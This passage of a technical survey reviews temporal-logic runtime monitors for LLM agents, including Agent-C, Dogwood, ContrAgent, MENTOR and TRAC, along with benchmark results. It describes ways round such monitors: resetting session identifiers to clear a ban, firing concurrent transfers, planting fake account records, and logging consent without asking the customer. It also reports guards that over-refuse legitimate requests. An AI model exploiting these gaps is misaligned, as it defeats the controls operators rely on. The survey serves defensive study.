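Turning each score into "true" or "false" also loses information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* describes an agent trying to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message is confidential and a 25% chance that the second is. With a threshold of 50%, both labels are "false" and the monitor allows the call. But the chance that at least one message is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. The paper's method calculates an upper bound on the combined risk without assuming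 independence, so it would block the call at the same threshold. The bound holds only if the error rates stay valid when an attacker is involved.

Sapien limits the damage from a wrong judgement by using the judge only as an additional restriction. If the user wants to send Alice a summary of a file, exact tests require the agent to read that file and send one mail to her address. The judge then compares the mail with the file. If the judge makes a mistake, Alice may receive a bad summary, but the mail cannot go to anyone else.

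### Events without a definite order

When an agent makes several calls at once, checking them one at a time is not always enough. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from Dogwood, Amazon's policy language for agents. An agent with a transfer limit of $5,000 requests three transfers of $2,000 before any of them has finished. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because the total is still zero, while one that adds up requests blocks the third.

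The same problem affects single-use approvals. If a transfer uses up its approval only when it completes, two transfers sent together can both rely on the same approval. LeanGuard avoids this by recording a reservation before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat the operation while its outcome is unknown.

When several agents run on different machines, there may be no single order of events. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, considers a group of agents that review software changes, in which the TestRunner runs tests and the Committer decides whether to merge the change.

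1. The TestRunner reports that the change has passed its required tests.
2. The Committer receives this report.
3. A further test fails, and the TestRunner sends a second report.
4. The Committer merges the change before the second report arrives.

The test failure and the merge could not have influenced each other, so a log can list either one first. The LTL rule "no merge after a failed test" is violated only if the log lists the failure first.

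Bollig's logic avoids this ambiguity by using only events that the deciding agent could have heard about. Its operator @TestRunner(φ) evaluates φ at the latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer. It also uses "since": φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at the present event or an earlier one and φ has been true at every event after that. The condition on test results is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

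This requires a visible pass with no visible failure or restart after it. A separate condition checks that the result is for the same version of the change.

Each agent tracks visibility with a vector clock, a list that counts the events it has heard about from each agent. It increases its own count at every event and attaches the list, along with the truth values it has computed, to every message. The receiver keeps the larger of the two counts for each agent and copies the sender's information wherever the sender's count is higher. Bollig proved that the monitor always gives the correct answer for the visible events, and checked the core of the proof in Lean. For the code review, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

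The proof does not make the merge safe. The monitor allows the merge because the failure report is still in transit, but a central monitor that had received the report would block it. A company that needs to account for such failures has to send all relevant events through one monitor and make the Committer wait for its decision.

### From a written rule to a formula

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into logic. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. They generated 1,475 LTL formulas, described each one in English four ways, and asked the models to recover the formula. An answer counted as correct if Spot found it logically equivalent to the original.

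| Model | Without examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Accuracy was lower for formulas whose smallest Büchi automaton was larger, and automaton size was more strongly associated with errors than sentence length or formula depth. Many of the formulas were more complicated than a typical company rule, with up to nine nested temporal operators, and newer models may do better. But Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 76.2% on a set of simpler formulas from an earlier benchmark.

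These tests used placeholder names for the propositions. When Bayat and colleagues instead used instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell to 48.4%. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), which introduced the earlier benchmark, also identifies linking phrases to propositions as a weakness of existing systems. For an agent, making that link means deciding which tools and arguments count as "sending data outside".

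Some incorrect formulas look reasonable. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that, for one requirement, models often reversed an if-then condition. Suppose *s* means that the agent sends a message and *b* that the recipient is on an approved list. "Send only to approved recipients" is G(*s* → *b*). The reversed formula, G(*b* → *s*), allows messages to anybody.

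Testing a formula on examples can catch such mistakes. Bollig asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra, to write each of two workflows three times using his logic. In one attempt, the agent applied "since" to the history of the wrong participant, but it found the error with its own tests and corrected the formula. All six final workflows gave the expected results. The tasks were small, but unlike the models in the translation benchmark, the agent could run its formulas. MENTOR similarly checks its formulas against traces labelled by a second model.

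A person who knows the policy should also review the result. Bayat and colleagues convert each formula back into English with fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to confirm it. Sankar and colleagues had software draft their Lean policies, then reviewed and corrected the 45 rules by hand, but two are still stricter than the written policies.

Sapien cannot rely on such a review because it writes a new policy for every task. To keep attackers from influencing the policy, the model that writes it initially has access only to the user's request and the tools' documentation. It can still make wrong assumptions about the data. In one task, its policy looked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

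### Dogwood

Dogwood is a language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in August 2026. It extends Cedar, an access-control language that evaluates each request in isolation, by adding conditions on earlier events in the same session. AWS has since used Dogwood in Strands Box, a sandbox for agents. It also works with AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, where a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request.

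According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can require that an event occurred within a certain period or that a condition has held since an event. It can also count events or add up amounts. In an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may transfer money only to an account it has looked up within the last hour. The rule compares the account number in the look-up's result with the one in the transfer request, so it needs no separate proposition for each account.

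Dogwood distinguishes between requests, successful results and errors, and choosing the wrong one can change what a rule does. Suppose a company wants the agent to wait one minute between transfers. It can forbid any transfer within a minute of the last completed one. If the rule refers to the last request instead, it blocks every transfer, because the history already includes the current request.

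Dogwood's conditions are written in a form of first-order temporal logic, which can refer to data values and lengths of time. The open-source interpreter that InfoQ describes evaluates them on the recorded history, instead of using a Büchi automaton, and passes the result to Cedar, which makes the decision. This makes it easy to compare values and calculate totals, but the time for each decision can depend on the length of the history, whereas the time to update an automaton does not.

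The rules can also refer only to past events. The mail rule fits this form because it forbids outside mail if the agent has read a confidential record and no approval has arrived since. But for the audit rule, the rule writer has to separately ban closing an empty log, a restriction our monitor found by trimming. Cedar's policy analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, and AWS still lists rules that require something to happen eventually as a planned feature.

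Each condition can look back at most 24 hours, so in a longer session the ban on outside mail would lapse a day after the agent read the salary file, even without an approval.

The history also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. A ban that depends on an earlier event can be evaded in the same way. An agent that controls the identifier could read the salary file in one session and send the mail in the next. Rules that require an earlier event are safer, because a new session has no history and the gateway refuses the call. The software around the model should therefore choose the identifier and prevent the agent from changing it.

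## What tests on language agents have measured

The proofs establish which calls a correct monitor blocks, but not how often an agent would break the rules without a monitor or whether it can still finish its work after a call is blocked. The experimental evidence comes from related temporal monitors, not from the Büchi construction itself. Agent-C uses a constraint solver, ContrAgent and TRAC rewrite formulas after each event, and MENTOR solves a game. Most of these systems check, before a call runs, whether the session could still satisfy the rules afterwards, so their results are a reasonable guide to how an active-state monitor would perform.

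### Compliance, completed tasks and harm

The tests measure three things. Compliance is the share of sessions in which the agent broke no rule, though some tests use a weighted score instead. Task completion is the share in which the agent did what the user legitimately wanted. Harm is the share in which somebody got the agent to achieve a forbidden goal.

A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. A monitor that refuses every call complies perfectly with most safety rules and causes no harm, but it also prevents the agent from completing any tasks. Breaking a rule also doesn't always lead to harm. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a monitor on 17 shop tasks in which a simulated customer wanted something forbidden. The agent broke a rule in 13 tasks but carried out the customer's whole plan in only five.

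A model can also give correct answers more often than another while following the correct procedure less closely. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs, with an average compliance score of 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 for compliance but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs.

### Agent-C and its perfect score

In Agent-C, developers write rules with templates such as "Before" and "After", which can refer to arguments, earlier results and stored data. One rule allows the agent to open an order only after a look-up has identified the user as the order's owner. When the model writes a call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including the new call, into logical formulas. The Z3 solver then searches for a continuation of the trace that satisfies them. The call runs only if Z3 finds one within two minutes.

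If the company controls the model's text generation, Agent-C can discard the rejected call and have the model write another from that point. With commercial models, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. It has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they added 17 adversarial tasks for each. They repeated the experiments three times. The results for the two commercial models were:

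| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 alone | GPT-5 alone | Either model with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, ordinary shop tasks | 93.0% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Compliance, ordinary airline tasks | 70.0% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Compliance, adversarial shop tasks | 23.5% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Compliance, adversarial airline tasks | 47.1% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Harm, adversarial shop tasks | 29.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Harm, adversarial airline tasks | 11.8% | 2.0% | 0% |

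The overall rates without Agent-C, 77.4% and 83.7%, are averages over all 199 tasks, so they don't show how much worse Sonnet 4.5 did when the customer tried to get around the rules.

For the open-weight Qwen3 models, Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard's judge model and AgentSpec's hand-written rules. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, in the shop. "Utility" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

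| Guard | Compliance, ordinary tasks | Utility | Harm, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

DynaGuard doubled compliance, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a guard, and harm was no lower. Agent-C had the highest utility on the shop tasks with all three Qwen3 models. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

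### Why 100% is less surprising than it looks

Agent-C runs a call only if the session can still satisfy the rules. If a researcher scores the finished session against the same rules, a perfect result follows almost directly from the soundness theorem. That result is a useful check that the software works and that no call bypassed it, but it cannot show that the rules express what the company wanted.

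The score could still have been lower if the code contained a bug or the agent ended a session with a duty unmet. Agent-C ends such a session with an error marker, whereas a monitor with an end event would keep it open.

The harm figure is not independent either. Kamath and colleagues count a session as harmful only if the agent breaks the policy and completes the forbidden task, so 100% compliance implies 0% harm.

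A compliance score also depends on whether the labels are accurate. Some of the shop's rules require the customer's explicit consent, which the agent records in the trace by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. The monitor can check that this call came before the action, but the tool only records an approval, so an agent that calls it without asking the customer would still score as compliant.

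The violation rates without a monitor are more informative, because they show how many violations there were to prevent. Utility is also informative, because the benchmark tests task completion separately, and theorems about blocking violations do not guarantee that the agent will complete the task.

### Whether agents still finish their tasks

With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5's utility rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on the shop tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks. GPT-5's rose from 71.0% to 73.6% and from 38.0% to 42.8%. The abstract of Kamath and colleagues' 2026 ICLR paper combines the two sets of tasks, giving a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. An earlier version's abstract gives higher figures, 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, but averaging that version's own results, weighted by number of tasks, gives the same figures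 as the ICLR abstract.

Utility counts only sessions that comply with the rules, so if an agent without a monitor completes a task but breaks a rule, the session counts as a failure. Some of these gains may therefore come from tasks that the agent would have completed anyway. Strict blocking did not stop these agents from working, at least on this benchmark.

The way an agent recovers from a blocked call also affects utility. With the smallest Qwen3 model, Kamath and colleagues compared rewriting only the rejected call with resending the whole prompt. Compliance was 100% with both methods, but utility in the shop was 42.1% with rewriting and 36.5% with resending. Rewriting also used about 40% less output text.

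Xiao and colleagues asked a similar question about ContrAgent, using the SOPBench benchmark. Each SOPBench task has a written procedure and a label marking whether the procedure permits the user's request. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including a bank, a library and a hotel.

| Setting | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked | Median extra time per task |
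|---|---|---|---|
| model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The first column matters most. Xiao and colleagues built their contracts from the benchmark's own procedures, so ContrAgent was likely to have a high rate of correct blocks. Prompting and the judge model achieved similar rates only by also refusing many legitimate requests, whereas ContrAgent refused hardly any.

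The gap was larger for complicated procedures. When a procedure had ten or more constraints, the prompted model completed 18% of the permitted requests, while ContrAgent completed at least 77% at every level of complexity. The effectiveness of prompting also depended heavily on the model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent blocked 45% of forbidden requests instead of 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

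In the healthcare tests, ContrAgent reduced the share of requests completed from 90% to 83%. The agent received an explanation of the block and could have tried again, but it didn't. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent was developed from that company's software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Scoring against somebody else's rules

MENTOR better shows what happens when the monitor's rules and the scorer's rules come from different sources. Language models translate the manual into the formulas that MENTOR enforces, while a separate benchmark program checks whether each session complied. A mistake in translation can therefore lower the score.

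Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR in eight domains from three benchmarks: four from MANTRA, two from SOP-Bench and two from AgentOrca. They left SOP-Bench out of their main results because its scoring program doesn't read the arguments of tool calls, and so accepts sessions in which the agent used forbidden values. (Despite the name, this is a different benchmark from SOPBench. AgentOrca, on the other hand, appears to be SOPBench under another name.)

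Each agent attempted every task five times, and the main score is the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded. This is a demanding measure. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its attempts, with independent errors, completes all five only 77% of the time. For two small commercial models on MANTRA, the scores were:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, alone | GPT-5.4 mini, with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5, alone | Haiku 4.5, with MENTOR |
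|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Every score improved, but with standard errors of five to eight percentage points, Haiku's gain in the shop could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 mini's 27-point gain for the airline is unlikely to be due to chance.

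MENTOR had the largest effect on weak models given simple procedures. Llama 3.1 completed all five attempts on none of AgentOrca's bank tasks without MENTOR, and on 76% of them with MENTOR's advice in its tool results. Qwen3.6 rose from 82% to 90%.

On AgentOrca, changing the model's word probabilities was less effective than giving it advice. But on MANTRA, changing the probabilities raised the scores of Llama 3.1, which had trouble following the advice, from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

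MENTOR did better overall on MANTRA than DynaGuard, AgentSpec and Progent, a guard that generates new constraints during a session. Anand and colleagues attribute much of the difference to MENTOR's guidance.

Compliance also depended on which model translated the rules into formulas. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for the main tests, and compliance dropped when they used weaker models. Kamath and colleagues had a more encouraging result with Sonnet 4.5, which wrote Agent-C rules from the shop's policy. With the smallest Qwen3 model as the agent, those rules gave exactly the same compliance and utility as hand-written ones, but the comparison covers only one policy and one agent.

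### When a repeated call gets through

Elkoussy and Perez used AgentLTL to test less strict enforcement on seven models, with twelve kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty and 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names such as `tool_a`, so the agent could not guess the procedure from general knowledge.

In the baseline setting, the agent worked without interference and was scored afterwards. Block-and-warn let repeated calls through, and soft-block ended a run after three violations of the same constraint. The scores are averages, and 1 means every run satisfied every constraint.

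| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models and raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85. But a repeated call can still create a bad prefix, so the setting measures how well a model responds to a warning, not what a strict monitor would guarantee.

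Elkoussy and Perez report that agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, so the override explains little of the remaining gap. Much of the loss probably comes from calls that the agent was supposed to make, which the score also includes but AgentLTL checks only at the end. Soft-block makes this worse, because ending a run early leaves every remaining step undone. Three models scored lower with soft-block than with no enforcement.

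Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B both did slightly worse under block-and-warn than on their own. Elkoussy and Perez have no general explanation for when enforcement helps or hurts. A strict monitor that refuses repeated calls without ending the run would be a fourth setting, and these results don't show how it would have scored.

After a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained using the compliance score, its compliance on two kinds of procedure it had not practised rose from 0.63 to 0.80, and its correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. Such training does not guarantee compliance, but it could reduce the number of calls a monitor has to refuse.

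### Predicting a violation

The active-state test concerns what an agent could still do. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, which also estimates what the agent will probably do. A language model labels each event, and formula progression updates the rules. TRAC then samples several possible next steps from the agent and counts how many would lead to a violation. If three of ten samples do, the estimated risk is 30%.

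When the risk exceeds a chosen threshold, TRAC can sample another output, add a reminder of the rule at risk to the prompt, or let a safer model take the next step. The reminder is easy to produce because progression keeps what the rule still requires as a readable formula. These interventions make violations less likely but do not rule them out, since the samples can miss a rare violation and the agent can ignore a reminder.

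Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC in three text-based environments, in which agents deliver packages by truck, cook a meal or carry out a simple science experiment. The rules concerned the order of events, such as one package having to arrive before another. Prediction and intervention significantly reduced the violation rate while largely preserving task performance.

They also tested whether a language model can find violations in a finished log without any temporal logic. Some of these models, used as judges, saw only the log and the rules in English, others also saw examples, and one group received the correct labels for every step. TRAC with a small model as labeller matched or exceeded much larger models as judges. In controlled experiments, the models' own temporal reasoning was less accurate when related events were further apart and when there were more rules and propositions.

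The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself running on perfect labels. TRAC could therefore err only through its labeller, while a judge could also misread the rule. But since progression follows the formal meaning of the rules, the comparison still seems a fair way to find out whether a model should do the temporal reasoning or only the labelling.

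### What recorded sessions can test

Running agents is expensive, so some studies apply their rules to sessions recorded by other researchers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* used sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each consist of several tool calls. The study checked them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules that can refer to data and time.

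Its five general rules each require approval before a risky action. The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and operating devices. On recorded sessions with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 ordinary sessions. They flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks.

These figures are weak evidence about temporal reasoning. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo sessions contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" flagged every payment, and a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same result. Only six of STAC's 483 records contained explicit approvals. Neither collection had timestamps, so the study could not use them to test rules with time limits.

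Two more specific rules did use the history. One flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account records the agent had retrieved. The other did the same for emails, checking recipients against the company's contacts.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| payment to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
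| any data sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Both specific rules missed a few more attacks but raised fewer false alarms. These percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o had only 25 ordinary banking sessions and 46 ordinary office sessions. The improvement was clear with recordings from all the available models, where the payment rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 ordinary sessions and added none.

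The payment rule also depended on accurate labels. In most of the flagged sessions, a planted line that resembled an account record made the monitor treat the attacker as a known recipient. The monitor was then changed to accept a recipient only if the agent had made a look-up that returned the name. This blocked every planted line in the test without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

The share of successful attacks flagged by the same fixed rules also varied widely between models, from 48.4% to 91.7% across 22 models. A company that changes its model should therefore test its rules again, even though the monitor works as before.

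Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo sessions, using contracts that block actions aimed at a recipient introduced only by a tool result, not by the user. For GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by less than one percentage point, to 71.8%. Another version of the contracts reduced successful attacks to 0.79%, but they tested it on the same attacks it had learned from. Even the first version used the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company would not have, to decide which recipients were legitimate.

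A replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a blocked call. Xiao and colleagues count an attack as stopped, or an ordinary task as failed, at the first blocked call, although a real agent might have found another route for the attack or recovered and finished the task. Their SOPBench test avoids this problem because the agent ran with the monitor in place.

Replays work well for measuring speed. ContrAgent's check took 0.16 milliseconds per call on a laptop, while the defences it was compared with that use a classifier or a language model need roughly 50 to 500 milliseconds. Agent-C's overhead is harder to compare because it includes rewriting rejected calls. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

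The choice of rules can matter more than the logic behind them. Both teams also used R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that its creators labelled safe or unsafe. The five general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. ContrAgent's contracts, which Xiao and colleagues wrote from R-Judge's own list of risks, flagged 87% of the unsafe records and about 3% of the safe ones.

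A single rule can also have a large effect on a score. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required compliance with the written policy, the figure fell to 0% in all three domains. But one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, was broken in 97–99% of Claude's successful sessions. Breaking it is less serious than sending a refund to the wrong account.

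Testing the mail rule on recorded sessions would require some in which a manager approves a message and some in which the manager doesn't. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found that AgentDojo could not provide these even with better logs, because each session has only one user message, so nothing can be approved later. In τ-bench, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded sessions contained a user's approval before the agent changed any data. Those sessions have no labelled attacks, so the study recommends a new benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.
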